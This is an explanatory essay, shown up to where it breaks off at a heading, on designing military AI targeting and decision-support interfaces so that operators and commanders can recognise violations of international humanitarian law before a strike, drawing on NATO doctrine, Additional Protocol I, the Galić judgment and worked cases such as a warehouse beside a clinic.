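# Designing military AI systems so that operators can recognise violations of humanitarian law before a strike

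## Operators, AI targeting systems and situational awareness

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of this process. Some software sorts intelligence and suggests targets to people, and some weapons find and strike targets without further human action. In both cases, international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight, still binds the people involved. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that humans bear responsibility for legal judgements and cannot transfer it to a machine.

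Someone has to know enough to notice when a planned strike would break the law. That person may be an operator, who reviews a system's output or supervises its actions, or a commander, who has the authority to order, approve or stop an attack. Much of what they know reaches them through an interface, the displays and controls that connect them to the system. Specialists in human performance call this knowledge situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

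### One target, from nomination to assessment

Suppose an analyst suspects an armed group of storing rockets in a walled building with a courtyard, at the edge of a town. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), sets out a targeting cycle of six phases. Before anyone considers the building, the commander of the joint force sets objectives and works out which categories of target would serve them, within those approved by the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body.

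A member state or a subordinate command then submits the building to a list of candidate targets, and analysts compile a file on what it is, where it is, what function it serves and why it matters to the enemy. Intelligence staff check the file's accuracy. Operations staff lead the next step, validation, which covers whether an attack would fit the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. A board then decides, normally with the force commander as chair and a legal adviser in support. It may put the building on the joint target list, on a restricted list with conditions such as hours when forces may not strike it, or on the no-strike list, the database of places that forces may not attack.

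A person or object on a target list may still be unlawful to attack. NATO states that the word "target" does not make an engagement lawful, and it requires a legal assessment before any attack.

Specialists next match a weapon to the building. They estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended casualties and destruction the attack might cause, and look for ways to reduce it. Once the commander approves, the building joins a prioritised list, which amounts to a formal order to attack it. The mission is then planned and carried out, and after the strike the staff assess what it achieved.

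At some point in this process, someone must also obtain positive identification, which NATO defines as recognition that gives reasonable certainty that a target is a valid military objective. NATO divides this identification into function and location. A file can have a building's coordinates right to the metre while its entry for the building's function is a year out of date. The bomb will then land where the planners intended, but on a building that no longer stores rockets.

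Forces use the full sequence in deliberate targeting, where they have time for files and boards. In dynamic targeting, they pursue targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and complete any remaining development and validation in the time available. The steps of this shorter sequence are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Allies have not entirely agreed on when identification must happen. NATO (2016) includes a reservation that Italy made to an earlier edition of the doctrine. Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always requires forces to identify the target during the execution phase, at the "fix" step. On that reading, a deliberate strike could rest on an identification from an earlier phase, possibly well before the aircraft takes off.

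AI can be used at nearly every stage of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases (goals, target identification, mission execution, assessment) and place AI systems within them. They judge that, apart from wargaming, using AI to set goals is so far more an aspiration than a practice. In target identification, by contrast, software can nominate a person because his pattern of life (where he goes and when) correlates with that of people already under suspicion. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe an American precursor, Skynet, a National Security Agency programme that reportedly processed metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people on their travel and contacts to find couriers for terrorist organisations. They also cover Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense applied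 image-recognition software to drone video. Before Maven, analysts had gone through such footage by hand, and by 2019 the department had more than four million hours of it.

Software that picked up unusual truck traffic might nominate the building with the courtyard as a target. Other software might help to choose the munition, and an American company has advertised a chatbot that does this. Some commentators hope that AI will improve collateral damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure, which would benefit civilians. During the strike, software can track a target or raise an alert. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to notify operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. Software can also help to assess the damage afterwards.

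Much of this evidence comes from journalism and company statements, and Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders can rarely establish exactly at which stage a system was used. According to an article in JUSTICE, a lawyers' journal, the Israeli military says that it uses AI only in the early gathering of intelligence, and that corroboration and review by legal advisers come later. Even if that is true in every case, early use still matters because the later reviewers start from an existing file. If software produced the first entries in that file, a mistake in them can remain uncorrected up to the strike unless someone checks it against another source.

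### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gathers or analyses information, or recommends an action, for a person who interprets the output and decides. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and many do more than one of these. For the suspected rocket store, a system might display every vehicle that entered the courtyard this week, forecast that a launch crew will return tonight, or recommend a strike at two in the morning with a particular bomb. The same researchers point out that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it.

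An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Most of the human work comes before activation, when the user has to judge whether an attack would be lawful in the circumstances the weapon is likely to meet, and can limit the types of target, the area and the duration. A supervisor may watch and be able to override the weapon, but it can function without one. Blanchard and Bruun worry that the situation may change after activation, so that a legal judgement that was sound when the user made it no longer fits the facts.

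If the software in an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, the weapon will strike the lorry unless something interrupts it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, the lorry is struck only if a person accepts the classification and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore centre on limits set in advance and a means of stopping the weapon, while safeguards for decision-support systems depend mainly on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

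In practice, the categories of decision support and autonomous weapon overlap. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same crew may therefore be working with decision support or with an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. Some experimental programmes also connect decision-support software directly to fire control, so that it aims the weapon automatically. This leaves fewer steps between a wrong output and a shot.

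### Perception, comprehension and projection

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with automated systems. Her 1988 definition has three levels, each dependent on the one before: perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status in the near future. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, have applied this definition to soldiers.

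If a vehicle drives into the courtyard a few minutes before the strike, the operator can perceive it only with a sensor that covers the courtyard at that moment and a display that shows the sensor's output. A satellite image from that morning would not show the vehicle, however sharp the image is.

Comprehension means recognising that the vehicle is an ambulance and understanding how this affects the plan. An object that IHL normally protects, perhaps with a patient and medics inside, is now next to the rocket store. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives an ordinary military example, in which a commander sees a number of enemy aircraft appear and works out how this affects the objectives. An operator looking for violations has to do the same, but with the objective of avoiding an unlawful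 attack.

The next step is projection, which here means judging that the ambulance will still be there at impact. Suppose the weapon takes four minutes to arrive, ambulance crews in this town need about ten minutes to collect a patient, and the ambulance drove in two minutes before release. At impact it will have been there for six minutes and will probably stay for about four more. To work this out, the operator needs to know the weapon's flight time, when the ambulance arrived and how long crews usually take. Even a very good live picture of the courtyard doesn't show any of these.

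An operator can therefore get the early steps right and still fail. One operator may see an ambulance but mistake it for a delivery van, while another may recognise it but wrongly assume that it will have left by the time of the strike. A sharper camera would help only the first operator.

AI complicates comprehension. When software labels a vehicle "truck", it has already done part of the interpreting, and the operator largely perceives the label. If the label is wrong, a careful operator can discover the error only if the interface also shows the image or other evidence behind it.

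Besides the interface, Puscas lists stress, workload, switching between tasks, team dynamics and the capacity of the sensors among the factors that affect situational awareness. Each team member needs awareness suited to his or her own responsibilities, and these overlap. The analyst watching the video may know about the ambulance while the commander, who can stop the attack, does not.

### The environment and the system

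An operator who watches an area through software also has to understand the software. Puscas therefore distinguishes knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the weapon's status and behaviour. For the weapon, she draws on earlier engineering research to ask whether the operator can observe what it is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. The equivalent for decision-support software is knowing what data it used, how old the data are and what kinds of object it tends to miss.

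An operator can be wrong about the scene while understanding the system correctly, or wrong about the system while seeing the scene correctly. In the first case, the operator may know that the video is live, the software is working and the weapon is in manual mode, and still believe the courtyard is empty because the ambulance has parked under a roof. The second case is at least as dangerous. The operator sees the ambulance and relaxes, believing that the weapon will not fire without confirmation, when someone has switched it to a mode in which it can.

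Sometimes operators misjudge both the environment and the system. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking the airliner for a fighter. In Puscas's account, an overly complex display made the controllers wrongly believe that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, which is an error about the environment. She adds that overconfidence in Aegis, an error about the system, kept the crew from challenging the identification.

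Operators' understanding of the environment and their understanding of the system depend on each other, especially when the system uses AI. Part of the purpose of decision-support software is to filter information about the battlefield down to what its designers thought relevant. If a courtyard looks empty on the screen, it may be empty, or the software may have hidden every vehicle outside the categories it searches for. An operator who does not know about the filter cannot tell which. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems can fail in ways that users find very hard to predict or even perceive, and that they are prone to fail in environments their designers did not have in mind. In turn, an operator who understands the environment well is better placed to notice that the software is unsuited to it.

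### What an approval shows

In most military uses of decision support, a person must approve a recommendation before the attack. The approval shows that the person acted, but not that they knew enough to make the decision. For example, a log may record that a commander confirmed a strike at 14:02, but not whether an ambulance appeared on the commander's screen or whether the commander knew that the list of vehicles was an hour old.

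Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement, and that the person may become a rubber stamp. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when operators passively approve what it recommends. They cite Israel's Habsora, or "Gospel", which reportedly leaves formal authorisation with people but produces recommendations in rapid cycles, with little to slow the process before an attack. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes judgement becoming procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* identifies a risk that forces in a hurry will rely on unverified output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking,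 makes this worse. These arguments rest mostly on reported practice and do not measure how often an approving officer lacked a decisive fact.

Approval steps are still useful because they make a named person responsible and give that person a chance to refuse. NATO's targeting cycle also has different staffs answer different questions, which should catch some errors. How many it catches depends on whether each reviewer has information that the previous one lacked. If the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander all read the same file, and it wrongly describes a clinic as a rocket store, all three can approve the strike without noticing the mistake, even if the legal adviser applies the law correctly. And a file that was correct when the board validated the target on Monday won't show an ambulance that arrives on Friday.

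When a building might serve both military and civilian purposes, NATO asks commanders to decide in good faith based on the information available to them at the time. When they use an AI system, its interface largely determines what information they have. A commander can therefore approve an attack on an ambulance in good faith because the display did not indicate that it was there.

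## What a person must know for an attack to be lawful

NATO asks commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have, but commanders also need to know which information matters. That is largely determined by *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and sets detailed rules on targeting in international armed conflicts. Nearly all of these rules depend on facts about the target or its surroundings, so an operator who lacks those facts cannot apply the rules, however well he or she knows the law.

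### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. This matters in current wars, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, because none of those three countries is a party. The strikes began on 28 February 2026, according to *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), an open letter from international lawyers published by Just Security.

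States outside the Protocol must still follow customary international law, the rules that states observe in practice and accept as binding. Custom also covers civil wars, to which the Protocol mostly does not apply. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary in both international and non-international conflicts. States have disagreed, however, over whether custom includes the Protocol's presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

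### Lawful targets, doubt and special protection

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse where an armed group stores mortar shells meets both conditions, but it no longer meets either if the group moved the shells out last night and has no plans to return.

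Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and certain associated groups. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An operator therefore needs to know what a person is doing and when, which a list of the person's contacts does not show. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including a bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as one. A target box drawn around two arms stores and the street between them could lead a crew to carry out such an attack.

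When an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the treaty requires the attacker to treat the person as one. A display that colours every unidentified person as hostile reverses this presumption. Similarly, under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action must presume that it is not. Neither article gives a percentage for how much doubt is enough.

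Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), even if that person is undoubtedly a combatant. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises that a person is in this condition or should recognise it in the circumstances. An attacker who fails to notice raised hands on a clear video feed may therefore still violate the article.

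Medical protection covers more than hospitals. Article 8 defines medical units to include blood transfusion centres, medical depots and pharmaceutical stores, and a unit may be mobile or temporary. Article 12 invites the parties to tell each other where their medical units are, but a unit remains protected without notification. Attacking a clinic is therefore just as unlawful if it is missing from the no-strike list.

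Civilian medical units can lose this protection if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian function. Article 13 still requires the attacker to give a warning first, with a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate, and to act only if the warning goes unheeded. The article also lists things that do not count as harmful acts: staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients, sentries at the door, weapons taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and fighters who are there for medical reasons. All of these can look suspicious from the air, so an operator who sees two armed men enter a clinic still knows very little about whether it has lost its protection.

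### Civilian harm, precautions and the duty to stop

Proportionality applies once the attacker has a lawful target. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage lie in the future, so the commander needs to forecast who will be near the target at impact and what the strike will achieve.

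Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

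The word "feasible" limits these duties. Wolf describes its usual meaning as practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On his reading, a force may forgo a further check if the military disadvantage of making it outweighs the harm it would prevent. He contrasts this with the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which applies regardless of any military disadvantage.

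Wolf gives an example in which a slower method would halve the share of software nominations that are wrong. If 20% are wrong, the slower method would remove 20 wrong nominations from every 200. If 1% are wrong, it would remove only one. The delay might be worth accepting in the first case but not in the second. Commanders can't make this comparison unless someone has measured the error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as a precaution in its own right.

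Finally, Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended, even after approval, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. Unlike the planning duties, this duty does not specify who must act, so it can apply to the operator guiding a weapon as well as the commander who ordered its use.

### The facts, their sources and how fast they age

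The table below lists the facts a person needs to apply these rules. The legal content comes from the Protocol. The sources and ageing times are rough judgements about ordinary cases, and the ageing times are not legal limits.

| Rule | Fact needed | Usual source | How fast the fact goes stale | Sign that should stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction, objects (Art. 52) | What the object does for the enemy now, and what its loss would achieve | Aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources | Days for a fixed headquarters; hours for a store | The stock has gone, or civilians have moved in |
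| Distinction, people (Arts. 50, 51) | Membership of armed forces, or what the person is doing | Live video, communications, reports from troops | Minutes for conduct; longer for membership | The person has no military role and is taking no part in the fighting |
| Doubt (Arts. 50, 52) | What evidence conflicts or is missing | Comparison of independent sources | With each new report | Nobody can resolve a real doubt about status |
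| Wounded and surrendering (Art. 41) | Whether the person can and will still fight | Live video, radio messages, troops nearby | Seconds to minutes | Raised hands, a white flag, a fighter lying incapacitated |
| Medical protection (Arts. 8, 12, 13) | Medical function, any harmful use, any warning given | No-strike list, aid agencies, emblems, live images | Months for a hospital; minutes for an ambulance | A medical function appears, or no warning preceded the attack |
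| Proportionality, harm (Arts. 51, 57) | Who and what the weapon will affect at impact | Pattern of life, weapon data, live images | Minutes to hours | More civilians than the plan assumed |
| Proportionality, advantage (Arts. 51, 57) | What the strike will achieve | Operational plan, current intelligence | Hours to days | The operation no longer needs the result |
| Precautions (Art. 57) | What other weapons, times, targets, checks and warnings are possible | Planners, weapon specialists, intelligence staff | Hours | A feasible option would reduce civilian harm |
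| Cancellation or suspension (Art. 57) | Whether anything above has changed since approval | Live sensors, messages from any team member | Until the last moment at which anyone can intervene | Any change that makes the attack unlawful |

Some of these facts go out of date much faster than others, which is a problem for any approval based on a single file. A hospital's location may stay correct for years, while a fighter can surrender between two frames of video. If a screen shows both facts with the same green tick, the operator can't tell that the fighter's status needed to be checked again.

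### A warehouse beside a clinic

In an invented case, a warehouse stands thirty metres from a clinic in a port town, and the two share a gate. On Monday, drone video shows men carrying long crates into the warehouse. Image-recognition software labels the crates "munitions" and recommends a strike on Thursday at 14:00. Of the two buildings, only the clinic is on the no-strike list.

The first question is what the crates contain. If they hold mortar shells, the warehouse contributes to military action through its use. If they hold medicines for the clinic, the warehouse may be a pharmaceutical store and therefore a medical unit itself. Two armed guards at the gate could be protecting either. Better evidence would be an intercepted message about the delivery, or several days of video showing where the crates go next. If nurses carry them across the yard, the attack should stop.

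Suppose two independent sources confirm that the shells are in the warehouse. On Wednesday night a lorry leaves. The Monday identification was correct, but the shells may no longer be there, so someone has to find out whether the lorry took them. A drone pass might settle this in twenty minutes. If a drone is free and the shells are not about to be used, it is hard to argue that the check is infeasible. If the armed group is already loading a mortar to fire on a nearby village, the check may not be feasible.

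To judge proportionality, the commander must also consider the clinic, which has forty patients and staff at 14:00 but only eight at 02:00. The planners have modelled the bomb's blast and concluded that the clinic's wall will hold, but the shells could explode too, and a large stock would wreck the clinic. A larger stock therefore makes the target more valuable and the attack more dangerous to civilians. A commander who sees a high target value and a casualty estimate that covers only the bomb has an incomplete forecast of civilian harm.

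Moving the strike to 02:00 would spare most of the people at risk. If the delay would do little harm to the operation, Article 57 requires it. A smaller weapon might collapse the warehouse roof without setting off the shells, or it might set off the shells without collapsing the roof. Weapon specialists should advise on this. A warning would let the patients leave, but it could also let the armed group remove the shells, so the commander has to judge whether circumstances permit one.

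At 01:50 a bus brings casualties from a road accident. No one on the team has made a mistake, and the warehouse is still a military objective, but the expected harm is no longer what the commander approved. The operator has to recognise the bus as a reason to suspend the strike, and can do so only if he or she remembers the original estimate of eight people or can see it on the screen.

### The reasonable commander

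The best-known test of how good a commander's knowledge must be comes from the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A majority of the chamber issued the 2003 trial judgment, ICTY's *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, and Judge Nieto-Navia partly dissented.

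The test compares the commander with a reasonable person in the same position, under the same time pressure and with the same equipment. It disregards what investigators discovered later, but it does not simply accept what the commander believed. A commander who had a report of patients in a clinic and never opened it has probably not made reasonable use of the information.

In declarations reproduced in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, states have tried to define what information counts as available. Austria declared that the information "actually available at the time of the decision" is decisive. Belgium referred to relevant information that is available at the time and that the commander could feasibly obtain. Australia referred to the commander's assessment of information from all sources available at the relevant time.

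These wordings could lead to different results when an interface is badly designed. Suppose a database records that the clinic moved its maternity ward into the warehouse's upper floor last week, but the targeting screen does not display it. Under a narrow reading of Austria's wording, the commander lacked the information, while under Belgium's, the commander could have obtained it by asking for a search, and a court would ask why nobody did.

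A report to the ICTY's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which Wolf quotes, points towards the more demanding reading. According to the report, a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify them. If that is right, a force that buys a system that hides relevant records can't simply plead that its commanders didn't see them.

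Article 50 of the treaty requires attackers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. But to convict someone of attacking civilians in a case of doubt, the ICTY required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An attacker who ignores a real doubt may therefore breach Article 50 without being convicted of a war crime. The tribunal also held, however, that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, which should worry an officer who approves recommendations without looking at them. According to Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, the Galić chamber found that the ban on attacking civilians has no exception for military necessity.

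Commanders also answer for the conduct of people under their control. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by those people, to suppress and report breaches where necessary, and to make sure their troops know their obligations. A commander who is aware that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to stop it. Article 86 extends to superiors who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who failed to take all feasible measures.

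For interface designers, this means that a warning on a commander's screen both helps with the decision and may later be evidence of what the commander should have concluded. That gives commanders a reason to want clear warnings, and possibly a reason to want fewer of them. Article 86 fits less well if the error lies entirely in the software, because it refers to breaches by subordinates, and a program is not a subordinate. The planning duties in Article 57 apply in any case.

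### Three stages at which verification can fail

Wolf divides verification into stages and argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies to all of them. Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects, or classes of them, the force may lawfully attack. Classification means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to such a class. Identification and location mean establishing that the person or object at a given place is the one the force classified.

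In the warehouse case, a lawyer may conclude that stores of mortar shells are lawful targets, which is qualification. Software then labels this warehouse a store of shells, which is classification, and planners match the label to a set of coordinates. A failure at any stage can put the bomb on a civilian building. Wolf illustrates a failure at the last stage with NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the attackers had mistaken for a different building.

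Soldiers who meet a target face to face usually need only one of the later stages, either recognising a stranger as an enemy fighter or recognising a named individual. Software that selects people from a database and then looks for them needs both, and errors can accumulate. If the nomination and the location each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 81 per cent.

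Classification causes the most trouble when software relies on what Wolf calls proxy features. Fighters are lawful targets because they belong to an armed force, and a uniform is usually a very good proxy for membership. Many armed groups wear no uniform, so software may combine several weak proxies instead. Wolf's example is Lavender, an Israeli system. According to a disputed 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, it rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using proxies that included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.

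Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which a person becomes a proposed target. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99 per cent of people who show every feature in a set are real targets, but only half of real targets show them all. Lowering the threshold finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Whoever sets it makes a decision with legal consequences long before an operator sees a name. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

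Wolf introduces the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classed as targets, but his worked figures give the share of nominations that are wrong. The two can differ greatly. If a town has 1,000 fighters and 99,000 civilians, and software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians, it flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than half of its nominations are wrong. A commander who hears "one per cent false positives" and assumes that one name in a hundred is a civilian would greatly underestimate how many of the people nominated are civilians.

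Human reviewers can catch some of these errors. According to the *+972* report, operators checked only that a person flagged by Lavender was male. This check removes women flagged by mistake but leaves every wrongly flagged man on the list. A better check would rely on evidence that the software has not already used and that distinguishes fighters from civilians.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

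The software might give the warehouse a score of 92 without any reasons. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers have argued that opaque AI can prevent its users from meeting their obligations under IHL. Others think a commander may trust a system that has performed well in tests without knowing how it reaches its results. The 1977 Protocol contains no duty to understand an algorithm. The disagreement is about what its phrase "everything feasible to verify" includes.

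Those who want explanations can argue that they help reveal why a system nominated the wrong person. Wolf describes software trained on data in which the fighters mostly come from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The software may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a fighter. If the force then uses it in a town where the civilians also belong to that group, it will tend to nominate them as targets. A commander who sees only a score cannot notice this error, but might stop the attack if the system also showed that the score was based mainly on clothing.

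On the other hand, the law has never required commanders to understand everything they rely on, and few could explain how a radar processes its signals. Wolf doubts that anyone could trace every step from so many features to a nomination in the time operations usually allow. If nobody can do this, it is not feasible. He also sees no inherent reason for software to misclassify more civilians than people do. If an opaque system proved more accurate in fair tests, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths.

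Test results are also limited because they describe performance across many cases under particular conditions, while a commander has to decide about one warehouse in one town on one day. Defenders of testing can answer that the commander then needs to know the test conditions rather than the software's reasoning. That answer is good for software that recognises tanks, which look much the same in most places, but weaker for software that analyses phone habits, which vary between towns and change when a war forces people to move.

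The treaty's text seems to support a duty that falls between the two positions. Commanders must know enough to verify the target, but they need not be able to retrace the computation. They will usually need to know what evidence is behind the recommendation, how old that evidence is, and how often the system errs in similar conditions. How much more they need to know depends on what other evidence they have. If a drone crew and an informant have separately confirmed the shells, the reasoning behind the score hardly matters. But if the score is the only evidence, a commander who can't find out what it is based on has little basis for saying that the doubt is gone. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons before use, but that review does not replace the commander's judgement about a particular attack.

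### Numbers in a proportionality judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the proportionality rule calls for a judgement about a particular situation and cannot be reduced to a calculation. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths at which some forces require higher-level approval for a strike. The United States and some of its allies have used such values, and Israel has reportedly used them in Gaza.

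Dorsey worries that commanders may let the threshold replace their judgement and treat any strike below it as proportionate. They may also anchor on the first casualty estimate they see and adjust too little when new information arrives. AI could make both habits worse by producing more estimates, faster, and making them seem precise.

There is still a serious case for using numbers. The treaty requires a comparison with *expected* harm, and refusing to estimate how many people are in the clinic does not improve a commander's judgement. Estimates also let a reviewer challenge a decision, because the reviewer can check "about forty people" against the video, unlike "acceptable risk". A cut-off value may even add caution if its only function is to send the more dangerous strikes to a higher commander. Dorsey herself accepts that AI tools can improve situational awareness and help to prevent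 violations.

Even when an estimate of civilian deaths is accurate, a cut-off based on it can't establish whether a strike is proportionate, because it leaves out the military advantage, which matters equally under the law. Two strikes might each be likely to kill three civilians, but one would destroy a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town and the other would destroy a few old rifles. The first may well be proportionate and the second almost certainly isn't, yet a cut-off of five would allow both.

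The military advantage is also much harder to count. In the declarations that WIPO reproduces, Australia and Belgium interpret it as the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, and Australia includes the security of the attacking forces. There is no agreed rate for converting this advantage into civilian lives, so Dorsey is right that a threshold cannot answer the legal question. Her evidence does not show that estimates are harmful when commanders use them as one input, and the treaty's wording makes some estimate hard to avoid. But a commander who approves the warehouse strike should be able to do more than cite an estimate of "below five" and should be able to say what destroying the shells will achieve today and why the expected harm is not excessive.

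### Lawful attacks that may still be wrong

An attack can meet every requirement in the table and still trouble the people who carry it out. The law permits an attack on sleeping combatants, because they are neither wounded nor surrendering. It permits an attack that will certainly kill a child, if the commander reasonably judges the harm not to be excessive. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", it also permits a force to skip a check that would have saved someone, if the check would cause a large enough military disadvantage.

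Other ethical concerns are about a way of fighting more than any one strike. Dorsey fears that people who see civilians as data points will find it easier to accept their deaths. Wolf concedes that precautions in verification cannot overcome these concerns or the worry that such systems make armed violence seem normal. A thousand strikes might each be lawful and together leave a town without a working clinic. Lawyers disagree about how far a commander must count such knock-on effects in a proportionality judgement, so advisers may differ on whether the loss is a legal matter or a purely ethical one.

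Operators need to distinguish an unlawful strike from a lawful one they think is wrong, because the consequences differ. If the crates contain medicines, no commander has discretion to continue. If they do contain shells, the clinic is nearly empty and the operator still thinks the strike is wrong, the commander may lawfully proceed or call it off. An operator who has only a "legal concern" button cannot accurately report the second case, and a reply that lawyers have cleared the target does not address the objection.

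## Showing civilians and protected places

An operator can object to a strike on legal or ethical grounds only after noticing the people it would harm. Information about those people goes through several steps before it reaches the operator's screen. For example, an aid agency emails the coordinates of a clinic, an analyst types them into a database, another program copies the database, and a display draws a symbol on a map. At any of these steps, the date, the source, the outline of the building or the whole entry can be lost.

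### No-strike lists and target databases

Staff enter the hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected places they know about in a no-strike list, then compare each proposed target with the list. The comparison can find only what someone has entered, so a clinic that opened last month and that nobody reported gives the same result as an empty field.

Even a correct entry can mislead if the list stores each place as a single point. If a hospital's point is at its front door, a planner who measures from there may treat the maternity ward at the far end of the grounds as open land. Crews also work from copies, which may be a day or a month older than the master list.

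A display should draw the outline of the whole protected site, give the date someone last confirmed it, and identify which copy of the site list is in use. If a search finds nothing, "no entry within 500 metres, list of 3 March" is a better message than "clear" because it reminds the operator that the list may be incomplete.

Databases of targets go out of date in the same way. American forces rely on MIDB, a database from the 1980s, and much of its content still has to be typed in by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

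If 1 per cent of the sites on a list change their function each year and nobody updates the entries, about 7 per cent of the entries will be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07), or about 70 on a list of 1,000. If the entries differ in age and the display shows how old each one is, staff with time for only 100 checks can at least check the oldest.

### Imagery and pattern of life

An analyst who studies a satellite image usually passes on a conclusion, such as the label "naval facility", which can stay in the file for years. The display should show the image behind the label and which person or program applied it.

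A file may carry the dates when the satellite took the picture, when an analyst last judged what the building was for, and when someone last edited the entry. If the screen shows only the last edit, correcting a spelling in 2025 makes an identification from 2013 look recent. To make a legal judgement, the operator needs the date of the evidence about the building's function.

A single image also doesn't show what has changed. A wall built last year looks in this year's picture as if it had always been there. With an older picture beside it, anyone can see that the wall has divided the site, and may ask why.

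The recorded pattern of life at a building depends on how long someone watched it. Suppose a drone watches a house for four hours on each of three nights and nobody goes in or out. The entry "no civilians observed" would be true, but it would cover only 12 of 72 hours, none of them in daylight. A family could have come and gone every morning. The operator would learn more from a simple bar showing the hours of observation than from that entry.

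Roofs, trees and cloud can hide people from sensors. A map should therefore distinguish areas where sensors detected nobody from areas they did not observe. If it leaves both blank, the operator may assume that the unobserved areas are empty. Grey hatching over those areas, labelled with the time of any earlier observation, would help prevent that mistake.

### Notifications and emblems

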